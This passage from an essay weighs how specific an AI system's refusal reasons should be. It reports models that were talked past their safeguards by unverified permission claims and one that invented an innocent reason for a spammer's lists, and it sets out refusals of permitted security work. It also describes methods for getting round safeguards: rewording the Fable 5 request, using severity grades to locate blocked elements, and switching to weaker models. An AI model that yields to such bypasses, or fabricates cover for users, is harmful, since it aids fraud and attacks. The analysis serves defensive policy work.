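A researcher could randomly assign attackers to receive different refusals from the same system. One group would see only "I can't help with this", another would also see the category, and a third would see the element that caused the block. A fourth group would get a false reason, to control for the possibility that a longer, friendlier message may change how hard people try, whatever it says. The target could be something harmless that the system protects, like the biscuit recipe, so nobody would have to produce dangerous material.

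In an experiment on whether explanations help attackers, the safeguard would have to make its decision before a separate program added the reason, because having to explain a decision might change which requests the system blocks. The reason also stays in the conversation, where the model reads it before answering the next message, so it can change the model's behaviour as well as the attacker's. To separate the two effects, the researcher could show the reason to some attackers but delete it from the text the model reads, and for other attackers hide the reason but leave it in the model's text.

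The results would have to include attackers who ran out of attempts, whom Zhao and colleagues' five-step table leaves out. With the success rates in the example, the researcher would need about 140 attackers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference after ten attempts. That is easy with attack software but expensive with people. The experiment would need both, since people and software may respond differently to the reason given for a refusal.

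None of the attack experiments discussed so far made this comparison, and there may be no published one that does. Zhao and colleagues' decoys and Kaneko and Baldwin's 2025 experiment both changed much more than the reason, so the evidence on one-line reasons is indirect. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment, attackers needed far fewer attempts when they could read the model's reasoning, including any about safety.

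### Published rules and rival models

Since a bare refusal already tells the attacker that one wording failed, a reason has to add something else. Often the developer has already published it. When Claude Fable 5 returned to service in the summer of 2026 after a three-week suspension, Anthropic released a long list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four groups:

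- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- High-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as breaking into a system to test its security
- Low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- Benign uses, such as debugging

Someone who asks for ransomware and receives the reason "cyber harm" has learned nothing that the list doesn't say.

The list is less useful near the boundary. Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that it would prefer to allow, including a large fraction of the low-risk group, so someone who has read the whole list still can't predict whether a particular low-risk request will pass. An element-level reason would help an attacker there, because it would show how the classifier behaves, which can differ from what Anthropic intends.

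An attacker can also switch to another company's model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested four leading models. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model to look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

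| Model | Approximate cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200, with none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200, with none found |

If explanations halved the cost of the search on Grok 4.5, they would save the attacker $29, while switching from Fable 5 to Grok 4.5 would save over $14,000. Random search with no human guidance found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody had to read a refusal to find those.

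The same figures suggest that explanations could matter more on a well-defended model. If a search there cost $20,000, an explanation that halved the cost would save the attacker $10,000. Switching to another model also works only if that model can do the job, and the open model in Brown and colleagues' cybersecurity experiment couldn't do the difficult tasks alone. An attacker who needs the strongest model available can't avoid its safeguards by using a weaker one.

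### What attackers' own logs show

Criminals who use AI coding tools often leave records of their prompts on the machines where they worked. Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected a large number of these records and published an analysis of them, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, in August 2026. The analysis found that the models' safeguards provided little protection. Most attackers used no sophisticated technique, and many just claimed to have permission, offered no proof, and got what they asked for.

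These attackers gained nothing from explanations because they received few refusals, and those came too late or were easy to escape. In one operation, a largely automated system broke into targets over several months, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had refused. Another attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to continue, then switched to an uncensored one that did the work. Another was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, and the model had already supplied the basic tool before it began to refuse consistently.

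An explanation may have helped a man running a bulk-mail operation. He wanted to send an "account update" to huge lists of people, and the model objected that they had never signed up for his service. It kept objecting when he argued about the law, but dropped the objection completely when he claimed that the addresses belonged to his former users. It also invented an innocent reason for lists named after other companies.

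With a bare refusal, he would have had to guess whether the problem was the law, the wording or the recipients. He learned from the model's explanation which fact he needed to supply. Still, he might have made the same claim without being asked. According to Talos, he had run the service years earlier, so its former users were an obvious thing to mention.

In another set of logs, a novice asked for a security test of a company's systems. The model refused and asked for written permission or a link to a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. This reply revealed what would make the request acceptable, and an honest tester could have sent the proof straight away. But at times the novice only had to repeat that this was bug bounty work for the model to continue. The explanation would have been of little help to an attacker if the system had checked the answer.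 Hiding the reason would not have fixed the main weakness either, since many of the other attackers claimed permission without being prompted.

The logs can't show how much an explanation helps an attacker, because Talos didn't compare explained refusals with bare ones or count how often each led to success. It also studied only people careless enough to leave their logs behind, and it couldn't always tell criminals from legitimate security researchers. The logs are evidence that many attackers don't need to know why they were refused, but they are weaker evidence that giving reasons is harmless.

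### The Fable 5 dispute

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), the company said the government had given no details of its concern in its letter, but Anthropic's understanding was that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* attributes the discovery to Amazon.

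Anthropic showed the White House's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She says Anthropic didn't pay her. According to her account, researchers gave Fable 5 code with security flaws, some planted deliberately, and asked it to review the code for security problems. It refused, but when they asked it to repair the code, it did. They then turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several more steps by hand.

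Moussouris calls this "the model working as intended", not a failure of the safeguards. She argues that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at finding flaws, fixing them and checking that the fixes work, all of which people who defend software have to do. Anthropic added that the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any rewording. Techzine's writer agreed that the bypass was "minor" at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

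The government's concern still has some merit. A model that repairs a flaw has usually located it, and a script that checks whether a repair works may also show whether an unrepaired system is vulnerable. If Anthropic aimed to stop people from finding flaws with Fable 5, the second request partly defeated that aim. How much this matters depends on which flaws the model can find. The known examples were easy, so they provide little evidence about whether it can find hard ones.

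Anthropic's list, published after the dispute, fits both of the model's replies. Under the list, fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign. Looking for flaws that other tools can find is low-risk, but Anthropic often blocks it as part of the safety margin. On this reading, the refusal was overcautious and the repair was what Anthropic wanted.

Moussouris's account doesn't include any reason Fable 5 gave for refusing. Suppose it had replied, "I don't search code for security flaws, but I can help you fix it." An honest developer would have known immediately to ask for a fix. The researchers would have saved perhaps one attempt, because anyone who works with code might think of asking for that anyway. When the acceptable version of a request is this obvious, an explanation gives an attacker little extra help, even if the consequences of getting an answer are serious.

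### When a saved attempt matters

In the earlier example, the reason made almost no difference to the success of someone who could try 100 times. That changes if the developer bans people who keep triggering refusals. If each refused attempt carries a probability b of a ban, the chance of succeeding before being banned is

p / (p + (1 − p)b).

The table uses the same success rates per attempt, 5% with bare refusals and 8% with reasons.

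| Chance of a ban after each refused attempt | Eventual success with bare refusals | Eventual success with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 90% |
| 5% | 51% | 63% |
| 20% | 21% | 30% |

Once bans are possible, patience no longer makes up for the lack of an explanation. Strict enforcement makes the attacker less likely to succeed with or without an explanation, but it also makes each saved attempt more valuable. An attacker who can open a new account after every ban, or whose attempts nobody monitors, is closer to the first row.

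The calculation applies to honest users as well. If the fraud trainer has to guess why a request for a bank notice failed, each wrong guess adds another refusal to the trainer's record. A developer who bans users for repeated refusals without explaining the refusals will therefore ban more honest users like the trainer.

Success rates as low as 5% are realistic for some current models. The security company Gray Swan tests how well safeguards resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance of failing on a single attempt for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing a 1.4% rate would need about 71 attempts per success on average, and a refusal explanation that doubled the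 rate would reduce that to about 36.

Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker may keep repeating an approach that never works or gradually find a better one. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in Gray Swan's tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. A developer therefore has good reason to stop long searches early, and an explanation that helps an attacker find a working approach sooner leaves less time to do so.

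Explaining a refusal may also help unskilled people most. An expert can often guess why a system refused and what a legitimate request would look like, but a novice may learn this only from the explanation. The Talos logs provide some evidence for this, since the novice who wanted a security test learned from the model what kind of permission to claim.

An attacker who gets past a refusal may still lack the skill to use the answer. Talos found that novices could build working malicious tools with limited functions but struggled to improve them. One person with a traffic-flooding tool had to keep persuading the model to fix things. Skilled attackers built far more capable systems. Explaining a refusal could therefore save a novice more attempts than an expert while adding less harm per success, although there are presumably many more novices.

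Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks treats expertise in cyberattacks separately from expertise in using language models. An explanation that reveals only where the boundary is gives a novice a little expertise in using language models. If the explanation includes the critical step in a dangerous process, the novice gains some subject expertise, which they can still use without the chatbot.

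### What reasons do to the model

Besides informing users, reasons can affect the model itself when they are used in training. Developers often teach a model to refuse with example replies that combine a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", with a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, a study from September 2026, researchers trained models on the reasons alone. These models wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, and their safety and resistance to jailbreaks remained comparable.

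The researchers blame the stock phrase for many of the false refusals. A model can learn to produce the phrase whenever a prompt contains a word like "shoot", and then refuse to help someone find a good place to shoot a photo. To learn to give a reason, the model probably has to pay more attention to what the person wants to do. The benefit also appeared when the researchers put examples of refusals with reasons in a model's prompt instead of training it on them.

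The study found that giving reasons made refusals more accurate but left safety about the same. More accurate refusals could still make attackers easier to spot. Suppose a service refuses 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones in a day, so one refusal in ten is for a harmful request. If it refused the same 100 harmful requests but only 400 harmless ones, the proportion would rise to one in five, and a user with many refusals would look more suspicious.

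The study varied the training examples but didn't observe how people responded to refusals, so it didn't measure what attackers learn. A developer could get both benefits by training a model on detailed reasons and having the application show users only the category.

Within a conversation, explaining a refusal might help the model keep refusing, since it can reread its own objection, or it might give the user something specific to argue with. The Talos logs include an example of each. The model helping with the traffic-flooding tool kept refusing despite repeated reassurances, while the one helping with the bulk mail complied after a single claim. Nobody knows whether refusing without a reason would have worked better in those conversations.

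Whether an explanation helps an attacker probably depends on the reason given. The reason "These people never signed up" depends on a fact that the user can deny. In another log, a model agreed to confirm possible flaws without changing anything, but declined to alter live systems "regardless of bug bounty context". This told the user exactly where the limit was, but left no missing fact to supply, because the objection didn't depend on permission.

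### Does effort count when people rate a jailbreak?

The Fable 5 dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a rating framework for jailbreaks that could assist cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, assessors give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood.

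| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools can do | Abilities close to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
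| Ease of discovery | Heavy spending, special access or specialised equipment | Anyone can look the technique up |

Assessors combine the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that offers nothing new is unimportant under the framework however easy it is to use. The baseline also moves as other tools improve, so the same jailbreak can score lower later. Anthropic published a draft before the Forum's, and Tom's Hardware calls the two "strikingly similar". Anthropic's draft illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but one that reveals it today scores zero because every scanner can already detect it.

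By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 rewording would score very low on capability gain, since other models could find the same flaws without it. It would score high on ease of discovery, but its overall rating would still be low. Anyone who considers the incident serious would have to show that the rewording also revealed flaws that other models couldn't find.

The rating therefore accounts for attacker effort through ease of deployment and ease of discovery, but scores both in broad steps. If giving reasons for refusals cut a search from 71 attempts to 36, the discovery score might not change. A published technique gets the full discovery score, however long it took to find. Kumari notes in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026, so the details may change.

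Explanations could have more effect on ease of deployment. Some techniques need adjusting for each new request, which normally takes skill. If the system identifies the obstacle each time it refuses, a novice may be able to make the adjustments, and the score should rise. An assessor could check this by having novices try the same technique on two versions of a system, one that explains its refusals and one that doesn't.

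## How specific should an AI system's reason be?

The system could answer the fraud trainer's request for a fake bank notice with anything from "I can't help with this" to an offer to write the notice for an invented bank. To compare the possible replies, suppose the request also contains a deadline and a link, and the trainer has uploaded an old training file. The system's rule is to write realistic practice notices, but never in a real company's name.

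### The bank notice at each level

| What the reply discloses | What the trainer learns | What a fraudster learns | What either learns about fraud itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the system blocked the request | Nothing about the cause | This wording failed | Nothing |
| The category, fraud | Which suspicion to answer | The system recognised the purpose | Nothing |
| The rule against posing as a real company | What to change, now and in future requests | An invented company will pass, and claiming to be a trainer won't help | Nothing |
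| The element, the bank's name | Which detail to change | Which detail to change | Almost nothing, since the name obviously matters |
| The change, an invented bank | How to get the notice | How to get a notice that lacks only a real name | Almost nothing |

Naming the category usually helps the trainer more than the fraudster. A reply carries −log2(p) bits of information for someone who had given it a probability of p. A trainer who thought eight causes equally likely gains 3 bits from the word "fraud". A fraudster generally knows that the request is meant for fraud, so might already be 90% sure of the cause and gain only 0.15 bits. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

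Stating the rule is more useful than naming the element that caused the refusal to a trainer who returns next month for a fake courier notice, because the rule covers that request too. It is more useful to a fraudster for the same reason. Naming the element sounds more specific but can be less helpful. A trainer who learns only that the bank's name was the obstacle may substitute another real bank's name and be refused again.

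Offering to use an invented bank solves the trainer's problem, but a fraudster can type a real name into the finished notice in a few seconds. The rule against using real bank names therefore protects very little, and hiding it would not protect much more. A developer who wanted to keep realistic notices away from fraudsters would need a different rule, such as refusing to write any of them.

None of the five replies teaches anyone how to commit fraud. For a dangerous laboratory process, the last two could create an attention hazard.

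### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promises to be transparent with users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products about "the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour. It does this mainly by publishing the Spec, so the promise doesn't guarantee a detailed reason for any particular refusal. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require them to. The trainer could read the general rules in advance and still not know which one had blocked the notice.

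In the 2025 Spec's examples, the model gives no reason when it refuses to help with a biological threat, but gives one when it refuses to explain how to make a bomb. Anyone who sends either request already knows the objection, so the examples alone don't show why the model should treat the two differently. Withholding the reason would matter more for a biology question whose connection to weapons isn't obvious.

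The Spec's general advice for refusals is that the model should make clear what it can't help with, avoid implying that the user has bad intentions, and offer a safe alternative if there is one. A model can follow this advice and still say little about why it refused.

OpenAI also says that when the law requires a model to leave something out of an answer, the model should mark the omission by type and rationale "without disclosing the redacted content itself". For example, if a court banned publishing a witness's name, the model could say it left out a name because of a court order. This is close to a pure category-level reason. The reader learns that the answer is incomplete and why, and can try to challenge the order.

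For less serious harms, OpenAI accepts that people will sometimes get around a refusal by rewording the request. In the Spec's example, the model declines to help someone get away with shoplifting but may tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for. A thief could pose as the shopkeeper, and OpenAI already expects some people to do this kind of thing. A refusal that revealed that the shopkeeper's question was acceptable would save the thief only an attempt or two.

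OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it reorganises the guidance around five values, which include honesty and transparency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi calls it "philosophically and practically similar" to the previous edition, with the same red lines. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older bomb and biology examples have the same weakness, because neither shows how much to tell the trainer.

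According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks the form of a reply should depend on the user's preferences. This change could affect how refusals read. Infobae also describes an example in which the model helps someone compare job offers and may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, if it makes those assumptions clear and lets the person correct them. The same reasoning supports telling the trainer that the model suspected fraud, since the suspicion is also an assumption the user may be able to correct.

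These documents describe what developers want, which may differ from what their models do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, asks for less explanation. Claude should decline openly and must not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort, but it doesn't always have to give its reasons. It should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. "I can't write this notice" would satisfy both requirements.

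thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A model that relies on its own judgement can explain more to the trainer than to someone asking about a pathogen. Outsiders will find it harder to predict what such a model will disclose, and a persistent user may be able to talk it into disclosing more. Decoy answers that conceal a refusal would be hard to reconcile with either company's document.

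### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced safe completion, a training method that grades the answer instead of the request, with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that the company made safe completion the Model Spec's refusal style in September 2025 and expected it to produce "more helpful and transparent" replies near safety boundaries.

This example uses invented scores to illustrate how the method affects explanations. Suppose a grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores to get the model's reward.

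| Reply to the request for a bank notice | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished notice in the real bank's name | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| "I can't help with this." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that identifies the bank's name as the obstacle | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Finished notice from an invented bank | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The bare refusal is completely safe but earns the lowest reward because it helps nobody. Adding a specific reason quadruples the reward, and writing the notice with an invented bank doubles that. In the last case the model doesn't refuse, so it only has to mention that it invented the bank, which tells the user roughly where the boundary is.

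*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that safe-completion training made models both safer and more helpful than refusal training did, particularly for requests that could be either innocent or harmful. It also reports that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. These results come from OpenAI's own evaluations of its models' answers, and they don't show what users did after reading an explanation.

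OpenAI illustrates the difference with a technical question about setting off fireworks. Its older model o3 answered in detail. GPT-5 declined, listed the details it wouldn't supply and explained that they "could enable harmful or unsafe use". It then referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment, and offered to draft a checklist of what to ask suppliers.

GPT-5's refusal is specific because it names the details it is withholding. But the user had already mentioned all of them, so the list reveals little about the hazard. If the user had asked for twenty details and GPT-5 had named only two as dangerous, the reply would have shown which two mattered. Repeating the whole list is safer than singling out part of it, although an honest user then can't tell which detail to drop.

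A grader that looks for harmful content would penalise a refusal that explained a dangerous step. It would probably not penalise "The obstacle is the bank's name", because any harm comes later, when a fraudster uses that information in the next message. Grading one reply at a time can therefore encourage a model to reveal where the boundary is, even as it discourages the model from explaining the hazard. A developer could counter this by grading whole conversations and reducing the reward for a reply that makes a later harmful answer more likely.

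Safe completion may also make it less useful to know where the boundary lies. If a model judges the request, a fraudster benefits from learning which words sound suspicious and which purpose to claim. This knowledge helps less under safe completion because the model judges its answer, and a notice in a real bank's name is just as usable for fraud however innocent the request sounds. The advantage shrinks if the model considers the user's claims when deciding whether its answer is safe.

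In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teaser phrases such as "If you want…", which resemble the offers at the end of some refusals. The company presented the change as an improvement in tone and didn't mention safety.

### What a refusal code gives away

The main services differ in what they send an application's developer after a classifier blocks a request.

| Service | What the application's developer receives | What the developer doesn't receive |
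|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | A stop signal, usually with a category and a one-line explanation | The element or a severity grade, and in some cases the category |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | A category, a severity grade, and whether the prompt or the answer was at fault | The element |
| OpenAI's image generator | In newer errors, a category and the stage of the block | The element or a severity grade |
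| Google Cloud's image generator | A code for one of 13 categories, which usually also shows the stage | The element or a severity grade |

A fixed list of codes limits how much any one refusal can disclose. A choice among 13 categories carries at most log2(13), or about 3.7, bits of information, however cleverly someone constructs the request. A model that writes its own reasons has no such limit.

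A severity grade can help an attacker find the objectionable elements of a request one at a time, even though it doesn't name them. Suppose a request has 12 removable elements, three of them objectionable. The filter grades the request high if all three are present, medium with two, low with one and safe with none. It blocks medium and high, as Microsoft's sample configuration does.

If the attacker sees only whether the request passes, removing a single element always produces another refusal, so the attacker has to remove at least two. Only three of the 66 possible pairs work, and trying pairs in random order takes about 17 attempts on average. If the attacker can also see the grade, they can tell when they have removed an objectionable element, because the grade drops from high to medium. They leave that element out and continue down the list until the grade drops again and the request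 passes. This takes 6.5 attempts on average. Removing many elements at once might be quicker, but would lose more of the request.

Severity grades are useful to developers, for example when adjusting a filter that blocks too much. Developers can keep the grade in their own logs and show the user only the category. If the service returns a stop signal with no category or grade, they can only apologise or guess at the cause, and a wrong guess may send an honest user looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

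### Which refusals people prefer

Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred partial compliance, which suggests that people care more about getting some help than about the exact form of a refusal. The researchers also found that language models rarely gave partially compliant replies on their own, and that reward models, which score replies during training, rated such replies too low.

This doesn't show that people want more specific reasons. The trainer would presumably rather have a notice from an invented bank than a perfect explanation of why the model won't write one. A model that presented a partial answer as complete would also violate Anthropic's requirement to decline openly. It could add "I've kept this general because the details could enable fraud", but people might then like the answer less.

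The ratings measured how people perceived the replies, not whether they went on to evade the safeguards. A satisfying reply may remove someone's reason to try again, or it may give them a better idea of what to try next, and the rating could be the same in either case.

### Where naming only the category fails

Naming the category but withholding the element works reasonably well for the bank notice. In other cases, how well this works depends on how broad the category is.

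A category is useful if an honest person can respond to it. If the stated reason is "fraud", the trainer can explain the training course or ask for a list of warning signs instead. "Harm" and "policy violation" are categories too, but the trainer learns little more from them than from a bare refusal. A trainer who is told only "policy violation", for example, has to guess which policy the request violated.

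Narrower categories help until choosing one amounts to naming the element. A developer could divide fraud into several types, including "impersonating a company". If the notice mentions only one company, that category identifies the bank's name as surely as quoting it would. Google's celebrity code had the same effect on a prompt that contained a single name. How much a category discloses therefore depends partly on the request, so a developer can't judge it from the list of categories alone.

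An accurate category can also leave an honest user stuck. The trainer who sees "fraud" will probably explain that the notice is for staff training. Under the rule in this example, the purpose makes no difference, so the system refuses again. The trainer may conclude that the system didn't believe the explanation, when the problem was the bank's name. Adding "Explaining your purpose won't change this" would spare the trainer a pointless explanation without revealing that the name caused the refusal. It would also spare a fraudster from inventing a purpose, but that attempt would have failed anyway.

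Suppose instead that the cause was the uploaded file, which contains a real fraudulent email from years ago. The trainer could keep rewriting the request without success while the file was still attached. The system could reply, "Something in the uploaded file raised a concern about fraud." This tells the trainer where to look without quoting the line. An attacker who had hidden a harmful request in a file would learn that the filter had read it, which is useful, but much less useful than knowing the exact words that triggered the block.

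Withholding the element can waste a lot of honest users' time when most refusals are mistakes. Suppose a service refuses 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day, and naming the element would save each honest user ten minutes, or 150 hours a day in total. If the reasons also allowed one more harmful request to succeed each day, the developer would have to weigh those hours against the harm from that request. The time saved could easily outweigh the harm from a fake notice with invented names, but not the harm from a biological weapon. A developer who gives the same level of detail for every category will therefore probably explain too little about minor harms or too much about serious ones.

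Sometimes even naming the category reveals too much. Suppose a student asks an ordinary-sounding question about an obscure microbe, and the system replies that the answer could help someone make a biological weapon. The student hadn't known the microbe had anything to do with weapons, and the refusal has now revealed the connection. The earlier calculation also reverses, because an attacker looking for a suitable microbe would learn much more from the word "weapon" than a fraudster would from the word "fraud".

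Legal omissions can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a model explains that it left out a witness's name because of a court order, and only two people could have been the witness, a reader who can rule out one of them can work out the name. The model has followed OpenAI's instruction not to disclose the redacted content, but saying what kind of information it left out was enough for the reader to identify it.

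Citing a wider category would reveal less about the microbe. The system could say that it doesn't answer questions about microbes, but this would be false if it answers most of them. A bare refusal is honest and doesn't mention weapons, which is probably the best argument for giving no reason, as in OpenAI's biology example. But it can't completely hide the microbe's connection to weapons if the system answers questions about every other microbe.

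## Should some people get a fuller explanation than others?

The student who asked about the microbe gets a bare refusal because the system can't tell a student from someone planning an attack. A vaccine researcher who already knows about the weapons connection gets the same reply, although a full explanation would tell them nothing new. A developer who knew who was asking could give everyone a short reason and give more detail to verified professionals, people who appeal, auditors and outside researchers. This works only if the developer can identify people reliably and those who get more detail don't share it.

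Security researchers have made a similar proposal about who should get answers. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) describes "differential access", a strategy that gives defenders an advantage by controlling who can use AI for cybersecurity. Even its strictest option, which denies access by default, would still give defenders priority. Anthropic and OpenAI now run similar programmes.

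### What the access programmes offer

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved users face weaker cybersecurity safeguards in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
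| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals must describe their security work and show a physical government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also supply their registration number and confirm that they meet certain security standards. For Red Team Access, these standards include background checks, and the applicant must provide evidence such as an accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

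OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak Trusted Access, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced security testing. According to OpenAI, individuals can apply only for Blue, and approval isn't automatic. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. OpenAI's guide to the programme gives no target time for a decision.

Members of both programmes get fewer refusals, but neither company promises them better explanations. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one member published, lists what the approval unblocks, such as basic penetration testing, and what stays blocked, such as ransomware development. If a safeguard still stops permitted work, the member can fill in a form and staff will review the block, but the email does not promise a reason for it. OpenAI lists possible causes of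 a block after approval, such as the request being too ambiguous, but does not promise to tell members which one applied.

Giving trusted testers a fuller explanation usually matters little, because a tester who gets an answer doesn't need to know why the system would have refused someone else. But if a company trusts someone with help in developing attack tools, it could presumably also trust them to know which detail triggered a block. The exception is a request blocked in every tier, where the reason might help a dishonest member get past the last safeguard.

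People can also use the tiers to learn about the boundary. If each tier allows everything the one below it allows, a request may be open to everyone, open only from the first, second or third tier upwards, or closed to all. Someone with an account at every level could learn which of these five statuses applies, gaining up to 2.3 bits of information instead of the 1 bit available from an ordinary account.

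The fraud trainer may get nothing from any of this. Anthropic's programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a block for fraud would remain.

### Complaints from people who were refused

In November 2026 a software developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a product the developer worked on. According to techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The developer read the requirements for verified access, objected to nearly all of them, and turned to open models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3. These models confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the fix.

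This is one user's report, and it doesn't include the exact request. Anthropic says everyday secure development, such as patching known issues, doesn't require the programme, so the refusal may have been a mistake. But it lists proving that a flaw can be exploited as work that may need approval. If the developer was refused for requesting such proof, a more specific reason might have spared them a lot of anger.

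The post complains of a wait of several business days. Anthropic's target was seven in an earlier October version of its page, before the two-day target for Defense Access. Some people wait much less. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports a block in the morning and approval about three hours later, which is still a long wait for a one-line fix.

Identity checks raise a different worry. TechRadar reported that users feared Anthropic would store their documents and use them for other purposes. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that a contractor, Persona, holds the images, that Anthropic can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them. This addresses the worry about misuse better than it addresses the techtipsy developer's worry about a leak.

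The checks can also fail without explanation. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that Anthropic verified them immediately, while OpenAI turned them down even though the identity check had succeeded. The message, "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time," left it unclear which of the two was the problem. OpenAI says its support staff can't override such a decision or give details of the checks. It also admits that it once removed some members' access through its own technical error, and those people had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back.

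Some businesses have agreements under which the AI company keeps no copy of their requests. Anthropic's programme normally requires them to give this up so that it can look for misuse, because a monitor can't connect the parts of a split request unless they have been kept. The techtipsy developer called this requirement a threat to intellectual property. Anthropic partly addresses the concern by letting organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models keep it, and others may later be able to store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI handles data retention separately from access, so approval for Daybreak doesn't include an agreement to keep no data.

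The strongest complaint is that some people can't qualify at all. Independent researchers can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however good their work is. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a year of business registration. At OpenAI, individuals in the Blue tier still face standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Users of other companies' tools have had trouble too. *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a user whom Anthropic told to apply through Cursor but who found no way to do so. Cursor replied that enterprise teams would come first. Anthropic has since opened two of its tiers to users of third-party platforms.

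The companies reply that looser safeguards carry more risk when they can't confirm who a user is or how well that user protects their account. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access. These are reasons to limit dangerous help, but weaker reasons to limit explanations. An independent researcher who isn't allowed to develop attack tools could still learn why a harmless request failed.

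Critics add that criminals can use open models instead of applying for access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that identity and use-case checks won't prevent all misuse, and claims only that they reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards.

### What a private appeal can reveal

Anyone can trigger a refusal, so its wording has to be safe for anyone to read. A reply to an appeal goes to one person, after a reviewer has looked at the case. If an old training file caused the fraud trainer's refusal, the reviewer could point to the exact line, admit that the filter had misread it and correct the decision. The trainer could also supply evidence that a chatbot has no way to check, such as a contract for the course.

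An attacker could appeal too, but it would be slow. In the example with five details and four versions of each, an attacker who learns about one wrong detail at a time may need 15 explanations. If each appeal takes two days, that would take a month, and a person would read every request. But users could post screenshots of the replies, and enough of them sharing what they learned could reconstruct a rule, just as Midjourney's users assembled its list of banned words.

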